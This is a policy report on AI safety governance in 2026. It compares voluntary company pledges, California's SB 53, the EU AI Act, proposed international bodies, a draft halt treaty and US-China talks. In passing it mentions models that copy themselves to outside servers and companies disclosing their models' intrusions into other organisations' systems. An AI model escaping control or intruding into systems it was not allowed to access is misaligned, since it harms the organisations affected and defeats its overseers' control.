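Two qualifications greatly weaken developers' promise to support evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators. Under the signed version, they will do so only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

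Proportionality is sensible because the signatories include Synthesia, which makes video avatars, and nobody needs to examine its models as closely as OpenAI's. But the declaration does not name anyone to decide what is "appropriate", so in practice the developer decides. The reference to existing practices weakens the promise further. A company that now gives evaluators one week with a finished model can keep its promise by continuing to do so.

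Developers also promised fail-safe ways to halt their models, though only for operations "within their control". The promise covers a model on a company's own servers, including one still in training or used only internally, which is valuable because many risks arise before release. It does not cover copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded, which matters for Mistral and other signatories that publish weights. It also does not cover a model that has copied itself to outside servers, which is when people would most want to shut it down.

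The phrase is convenient, but it is also accurate, because no company can honestly promise to switch off a computer it does not control. The drafters could still have added duties that a developer can perform, such as testing its shutdown mechanism on a fixed schedule or warning governments within hours if a copy escapes.

The wording also makes some promises weaker than others. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, but only "acknowledge" the risk that users will strip the safeguards from open-weight models. They also only "recognize" the importance of internal monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The signatories recognize the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents, which does not commit anyone to creating one.

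One potentially much stronger clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The clause adds little where the law already imposes such standards, as in the European Union, and developers have nothing to comply with where an authority has set none for frontier models. Its value therefore depends on whether governments such as Japan and Canada write their own standards.

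### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, published the ten Dumfries House Principles on 4 December 2026. They cover many subjects besides severe risk, including education, fulfilling work and the environment. On safety, they state that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that human accountability must hold where the stakes are highest, and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that they also call on developers to address "potential existential risks".

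Each principle has a list of practical implications, some fairly concrete. One is that when AI plays a part in very serious decisions about health, justice, education or security, the people affected should be able to appeal to a human (Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026)).

It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. The foundation's own announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions only "participants" from those companies and others, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, states that there is no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company would "welcome" the principles, which is not a promise to follow them. The foundation never meant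 them as a system of regulation, so it would be unfair to fault them for failing as one. But a journalist accusing a company of breaking them would first have to show that the company had accepted them.

### The texts compared

| Text | Who signed, and who did not | Main promise | By when | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Not DeepSeek or Alibaba | Publish and follow a safety framework with risk thresholds; withhold a model if its risks stay too high | February 2025 for the framework | The companies themselves; outside groups keep unofficial scores | No stated consequence |
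| Hiroshima reporting framework (February 2025) | 20 organisations in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Answer a standard questionnaire on safety practices | Regular updates | The OECD publishes answers but does not audit them | No stated consequence |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Not Microsoft or Amazon | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | An auditor the company hires; the Super Intelligence Force agreed the dates | No stated consequence |
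| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | 9 governments and 9 companies. Not the United States, China, Google or Meta | Disclosure, support for evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, and work on shared testing and incident reporting | No dates | National authorities, where they have set standards; outside evaluators "where appropriate" | No stated consequence |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | No published list of signatories; participants came from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten values to guide decisions | No dates | Nobody | No stated consequence |

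Abbott and colleagues designed their three measures for agreements between states, but the measures suit company promises reasonably well. These texts differ least on obligation, because none is legally binding. Mascellino notes that even the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Low | Moderate: a dated document with specified contents, but companies choose the thresholds | None |
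| Hiroshima | Low | Moderate: every company answers the same questions | Very low: the OECD collects and publishes |
| White House | Low | Moderate on structures and dates, low on what the controls must achieve | Low: each company chooses its auditor |
| Paris | Low | Low: no dates and many qualifications | Low: depends on national authorities |
| Dumfries House | Very low: companies may not have signed | Low, apart from a few practical implications | None |

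Compared with the Seoul commitments, the newer accord adds an outside auditor and the newer Paris Declaration adds governments as signatories, but neither repeats the Seoul promise to withhold a model that remains too dangerous.

Support for the two texts is also uneven. Google and Meta signed in Washington but not in Paris, Microsoft did the reverse, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. A company that dislikes one set of promises can sign another and still get public credit for taking part.

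### Have the companies kept earlier promises?

The best study of compliance covers an older set of promises, which the Biden White House collected between July 2023 and July 2024. Sixteen companies each made eight commitments on subjects such as outside testing, marking AI-generated content and protecting model weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

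The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero meant that a company had published no evidence that met the criteria, not that it had left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but they could have asked an outside firm to inspect them and confirm the result. The study is therefore better evidence of openness than of actual security, which outsiders had no way to judge.

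In March 2025, the month after the deadline in the Seoul commitments, the testing group METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. The other eight included Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu. The count slightly overstates compliance because it includes xAI, which had published only a draft that applied to future models. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published its framework in August 2025.

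The Seoul commitments do not define when a company has deployed a model, and a dispute over Google shows how this can protect a company. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the commitments. Google, which had called the March version "experimental", replied that it was honouring them. Most people would consider a model deployed once the public can use it, but no one had the authority to settle the question.

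The frameworks that companies have published are also weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in those industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could have closed much of the gap without new research. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on tolerable risk, specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, or include a systematic search for unknown risks. If a company does not state when it would pause, outsiders cannot tell when the strictest part of its Seoul promise applies.

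The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company conduct more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and it chose both the indicators and the panel. The ranking of the companies, which roughly matches SaferAI's earlier ratings, is therefore more informative than the exact grades.

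These scores are at least a year old. Since then, companies have begun to disclose some incidents that earlier promises did not cover, such as their models' intrusions into other organisations' systems. California and the European Union have made some voluntary practices legally required. Outsiders can now check more than they could in 2025, but these changes do not show that the companies' unseen safety work has improved.

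Companies can also change a promise instead of breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise from its policy not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued, and it added regular risk reports. That argument has some merit, but it applies to almost any promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, and the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors did.

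Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a training run even though none of its promises required it to. A company's written commitments can therefore be a poor guide to its conduct, since it may do less or more than it promised.

### Do the promises lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Paris Declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc. The same criticism would apply to every text in the table, since none has a penalty. After the Dumfries House announcement, Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that recent cyberattacks and the warnings about encryption showed companies could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. One doubt raised in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) is that the declaration may achieve little without the United States and China, even if its signatories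 behave well.

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point out that such commitments spread good practice quickly, create expectations that the public can use, and prepare the way for law.

The Seoul commitments support the first of these quite well. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the leading developers had published frameworks of this kind. Ten months later, 12 companies had. A treaty would hardly have been open for signature in that time. Some companies would have published anyway, as investors and customers began to ask about risk, but the approaching deadline clearly had an effect, because several published in the first ten days of February 2025. However, companies mainly adopted the practice of writing a framework, and SaferAI's scores show that some of those documents contained little.

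The evidence that public expectations influence companies is weaker. The British parliamentarians could accuse Google of breaking a promise only because it had made one. The accusation received wide coverage, but Google did not concede anything. Users, customers and employees can punish a company by leaving, but they first need to know that it has broken a promise, and vague wording makes that hard to establish.

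A broken voluntary promise can sometimes have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission may act against a company whose public statements deceive consumers. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. Applying this to AI safety would be harder, because a regulator could prove a specific statement false, such as "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December", but could almost never do so for a vague one, such as "We will support evaluation where appropriate".

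### From the Seoul pledge to California law

California is the clearest example of voluntary promises becoming law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act turned an industry practice into a legal duty. Legislators wrote into it that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

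The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors and their protection of unreleased model weights. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

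Much of the Seoul pledge therefore became law in about 19 months, which is fast for legislation on a new technology. A company covered by the act must now publish a framework, which eight of the Seoul signatories had not done, and follow it. It must also describe how it protects its model weights, the subject on which companies had disclosed least.

SB 53 omits the most demanding part of the pledge: it does not require a company to withhold a model whose risks remain too high. It also lets each company choose its thresholds. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Several AI companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The defenders are right that voluntary promises can become law, but the promises that became law in California were ones most large developers were already keeping.

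The penalty is small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. Enforcement also depends on the wording of the company's own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high", and the group argued that the company's framework then called for safeguards against misalignment that were missing. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general can now investigate what would have been only an argument about the company's good faith before SB 53, although an ambiguous framework makes the company's legal duty ambiguous too.

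European law gives officials more power. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Union had largely settled the act before the Seoul summit, so the voluntary commitments can be credited with only some of the detail in the later code of practice.

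A voluntary text may also delay legislation by making it seem unnecessary. Basu and Mascellino report that Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing" while resisting new safety rules. The signatories left room for a law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. If Congress copied the accord unchanged, every frontier developer would have to hire an auditor, but the auditor could still have other business with the company and would check controls against whatever the company intended them to do. Legislators would have to define independence and set a minimum standard for the controls, since the companies promised nothing on either in September.

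## Could governments agree on binding rules or an international body?

The 27 governments of the European Union have already agreed on binding rules for frontier AI. Governments elsewhere are still working out what to ask of one another, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, rejects international controls. A worldwide body with powers of inspection is therefore unlikely soon, but a smaller group of countries could agree on something narrower, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

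### What European law already requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computing power if they are comparably capable. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

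The law covers any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. A Californian developer that sells access in Germany must test the model, including by having people attack it, and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

The code of practice sets out procedures for meeting these duties. A developer that signs the safety chapter must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and large-scale manipulation of people, and must look for other risks too. Before release, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and normally has independent evaluators test the model. It must file a first incident report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security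 breach (including a model that copies its own weights elsewhere), and ten days for a death. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

Each company still proposes its own limits on acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but must now justify them to a regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer can challenge the decision in EU courts. The EU rules therefore rank high on two of Abbott and colleagues' measures, obligation and delegation.

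The law has two important gaps. It exempts military and national security uses, and it applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally is largely not covered. European governments have also softened other parts of the Act. Tanner and colleagues report that an amendment in summer 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from those of frontier developers, by 16 months.

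Other regions would find the EU's approach hard to copy. Its member states had a common market, an executive and a court long before they wrote rules for AI, and few companies want to lose some 450 million potential customers.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for its human rights court, drafted the first treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed later. But the convention binds only those that ratify it, and by the end of 2025 it had not received the five ratifications, including three from Council members, that it needs to enter into force.

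Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks, and give people a way to challenge harmful decisions. These duties apply fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, including frontier developers in most of their work, a government may choose "other appropriate measures" instead. The convention excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and a party need not apply it to national security. The parties will report to a conference that cannot impose penalties. Ratification would create legal duties for states but might change little for frontier developers.

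### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, contains three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
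- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at the launch. The countries outside Europe included Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the total was 21, but Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India had not signed.

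The request to companies has the firmest wording, but a company can adopt testing only for itself. Making testing mandatory requires legislation, which the signatories did not promise. They committed to even less on the international institution, because they agreed only to "explore" the idea, and a government can do that for years.

Some leaders have gone further in private. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Its standards are not legally binding, but its members review how well they each apply them. If Carney has something similar in mind, governments could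 create it without a treaty.

### The United Nations meetings

The UN's Global Dialogue in July had the widest attendance but the least power. Governments and others sent in more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of preparation. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four broad themes at the Geneva sessions. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that. Tanner and colleagues summarised a meeting of policy experts at which some saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. One speaker thought the UN could do most by coordinating existing institutions.

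The UN Security Council can bind every member state. In 2004 it required all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state groups, without waiting for each to ratify a treaty. It could in principle require every state to make frontier developers report dangerous incidents. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, and their positions at the meeting on 23 September 2026 differed widely.

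France called the Security Council meeting during its month as president. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report from China's state news agency, France's foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus among governments. China's representative called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, but doesn't establish what China would let an overseer see.

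The Council also heard from Altman, Amodei, the head of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Licensing would go further than European law, which requires developers to notify the regulator but not to get its permission. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions quickly (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

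### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not sign the Call at its launch, but it agreed a joint statement with Norway in November that covers AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). On 30 November Burnham set out a larger plan. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

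1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for purposes such as science and medicine and kept from people who would misuse it.

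The AI Security Institute's directors had set out the risks for Burnham a day earlier in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. The prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the directors' evidence. By OpenAI's own figures, for example, its research agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

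The first guardrail is hard to turn into a rule because, as De Zoete and Burnikell wrote in the letter, nobody knows how to ensure that a model will consistently behave as its developers intend. A government therefore cannot credibly guarantee such behavior, but it could promise to require particular steps, such as testing for loss of control or withholding a model that fails the tests. The second and third guardrails are easier to turn into rules, because a regulator can check whether a company reported an incident on time or let an evaluator in.

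Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. At the pace Amodei describes, several generations of models could appear before governments sign an agreement.

### Sovereignty and the American refusal

The G20 is a difficult forum for Burnham to have chosen because it works by consensus and its declarations are political promises without legal force. Its innovation ministers had already stressed national sovereignty in a statement on 2 September 2026, when the United States held the presidency. Sovereignty is a reasonable concern, since countries want different things from AI and voters can remove only their own governments. But a government can also cite it to refuse an inspection, and the third guardrail would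 then depend on each country's willingness to cooperate.

Donald Trump was blunter, writing in a September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Any compact the United States would sign under Trump would probably be as undemanding as the New Delhi declaration. Burnham could get stronger wording from a smaller group, but most frontier developers would then be outside the group, except where they sell to its members.

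### Four models for an international body

Supporters of an international institution often point to an existing one. The four most common examples do quite different jobs.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes safety standards for its 193 member states. Governments certify their own airlines, and the agency audits the governments. The audits matter because other countries can act on poor safety oversight. The United States, for instance, runs its own reviews and stops airlines from adding American routes if their country fails. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, and members would ban imports of AI products from uncertified countries and exports of specialised chips to them.

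The idea suits AI in that it leaves the daily supervision of companies to national regulators, which governments protective of their sovereignty might accept. But the standards would be harder to write for AI. Aviation engineers have a century of flights and accident investigations to work from, while AI researchers have no comparable record of what prevents loss of control of AI systems. The aviation agency also takes about two years on average to adopt a standard, which is a long time in AI. And a country can turn away an aircraft much more easily than it can block a file that anyone can download.

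In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Under the IAEA's safeguards, governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it and look for discrepancies. This works partly because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Advanced AI chips are also scarce, and few factories can make them, so an AI agency could start by counting them.

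However, nuclear inspectors know roughly what they are looking for. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as approximately enough for a bomb. No one has an equivalent figure for a dangerous AI model, and the same chips can serve a hospital or a prohibited training run. Governments founded the agency in 1957, but the treaty that made full inspections compulsory for most countries took effect only in 1970, and it exempted the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency that exempted the same countries would have little to inspect, so the United States and China would have to accept the kind of scrutiny they avoided under the nuclear treaty.

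The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies on peer pressure. It has about 40 members and no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding, yet more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them. Experts from other countries assess each jurisdiction, and the task force publicly lists those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat business there as riskier. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its national income.

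For AI, cloud companies, insurers and chip exporters could take the banks' role. If a country let developers skip testing, they might limit what they sold there. A group like the one behind the Call could begin such reviews within a year or two, without waiting for the US government. But this pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign markets. American and Chinese developers have vast home markets, and the United States supplies much of the cloud computing that the group would be threatening to restrict. Countries can also learn to satisfy reviewers without enforcing their rules well. The task force's own assessments have repeatedly found that countries score better on having the right laws than on using them effectively.

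Twelve European states founded CERN, a joint particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none could afford the large machines it needed alone. A "CERN for AI" could give scientists from many countries the computing power to study alignment and test models, and smaller members could train their own specialists there.

CERN's founders agreed that it would do no military work and would publish its results, which was fairly easy because its discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value. Frontier AI has a great deal of both, and publishing a method for building a more capable model could be dangerous. An international AI laboratory that tried to match the leading companies would need enormous sums and would add another competitor. If it succeeded, whoever controlled it would control one of the world's most powerful AI systems. A laboratory limited to safety research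 would avoid most of these problems, but it would need access to the companies' models, which the companies could refuse.

Standards, inspection, peer review and research do not have to come from one organisation. The Call's signatories named two of these functions and a third that is easier to arrange, which is convening states when something alarming happens. Nuclear accidents offer a precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and it was in force by the end of October. It is discouraging that they moved so fast only after a disaster. States could adopt a similar duty for AI without agreeing on what makes a model safe or letting inspectors into a data centre. It would not prevent a first disaster, but it could help other countries protect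 themselves from it.

### What states without frontier developers want

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. For many, the urgent worry is losing access to good models or having to rely on others' assurances that the models are safe.

Recent events have made both fears more reasonable. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held back a release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, sought reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. Some companies were turning to Chinese models because American ones were less available or cost too much. On testing, Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the White House Accord gives no public authority a right to receive the companies' audit reports and leaves out governments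 of the Global South. Without those reports, a health ministry in Nairobi cannot use the audits to check whether a model gives safe advice in Kiswahili.

China presents the World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap". Experts at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised were unimpressed, because the organisation offered no clear commitments and had few African members and no Western ones. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models, which governments can run and test on their own.

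The Call's wording on trusted evaluation for every region suggests that its organisers understood this, and Burnham's offer of his institute's help is a practical version of it. A stronger bargain would give states access to AI in return for restraint. Under the nuclear treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer went further in 1990 by creating a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs. An AI agreement could similarly offer members model access and money for testing centres in return for common incident reporting and controls on large data centres.

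States without frontier AI developers have some bargaining power. They can offer customers and sites for data centres, and their support would make an agreement seem less exclusive to rich countries. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left lasting resentment, because the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and still have thousands of warheads. Governments that remember this will probably want an AI agreement to put their benefits in writing and deliver them early.

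### The case for a halt

Some campaigners think standards and inspections would come too late and want governments to stop development of the most advanced AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records one such appeal. In October 2025, an open statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

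Supporters of a halt argue that nobody can yet guarantee control of much more capable systems, which the British institute and several developers now accept. If a failure could be irreversible, they say, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to continue. A halt in the form of a ban on training above a stated size would also give officials a fairly clear line to enforce, whereas deciding whether a company's safeguards are "adequate" requires expert judgement and the company's cooperation.

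The most detailed draft treaty comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They published it in November 2025. Its main clauses would work as follows:

- **Training limits:** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ could proceed under monitoring.
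- **Chips:** Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and larger clusters would move to facilities that inspectors can monitor.
- **Research:** Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Outsiders:** Members could impose sanctions on a country that pursued banned work and, as a last resort, disable its hardware.

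The training limit is a tenth of the European threshold, so no one could train any more models of the size that European law presumes to carry systemic risk, though people could keep using existing models. The limit of 16 chips has some basis. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would take about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations.

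### Objections to a halt

**Enforcement** is the most common objection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use as much electricity as a town. But a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, in a little over two years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 10²⁵. This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research as well as large training runs. The research ban would be the hardest part of their plan to enforce, because an idea for a more efficient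 algorithm is much harder for inspectors to detect than a stock of chips.

**Lost benefits** are harder to measure. If more capable models would speed up the search for new drugs, some patients would die because of a long halt. Advocates of a halt reply that most of the benefit would only be postponed, whereas extinction would be permanent. That reply is stronger the more likely catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. A halt would also affect countries unequally, since the United States and China would keep the models they have, while a country that hoped to build its own could not start.

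**Concentration of power** worries some people who take the risks of AI seriously. A body that can decide who may use large numbers of chips, which research is legal and when the halt ends would have extraordinary authority. Its leading members might be tempted to exempt their own military laboratories. But without a halt, a few companies and the governments that supervise them may acquire similar power. The treaty's drafters could reduce the danger by dividing control of the body, requiring it to publish its decisions, and making the halt expire unless members renew it, though opponents might then wait for it to expire.

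Scher and colleagues designed the treaty around a coalition led by the United States and China, because a halt that excluded either country would let one of the two largest AI powers continue. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

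## Can the United States and China agree, and could each check the other?

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to alert each other to serious incidents, but neither has accepted a limit on training frontier models. If they did agree on one, each could probably spot a very large undeclared data centre on the other's territory, but would need the other's cooperation to find out what the computers inside were doing.

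### Official talks since 2023

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, as Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) reported. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their AI industry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the dialogue mostly as another way to stabilise relations, like earlier talks on climate, while the National Security Council and the State Department, which led the American side, wanted to manage particular risks.

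On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022. The Lima statement remains the clearest restraint on AI that the United States and China have both publicly confirmed, but it is not binding, and outsiders cannot see whether a military has connected AI to its nuclear command system.

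The official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a new dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). American media named three topics for that summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and non-state groups' misuse of open-source tools. Neither government confirmed the list, according to The Wire China.

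### The September 2026 hotline

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the second day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). The next day, his government announced a new dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which the press soon called a hotline.

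The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September, and China's State Council published a separate statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news story on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
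| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Hotline | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese government, however, used "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters while both governments mean the same technology, but it could matter later if one side argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

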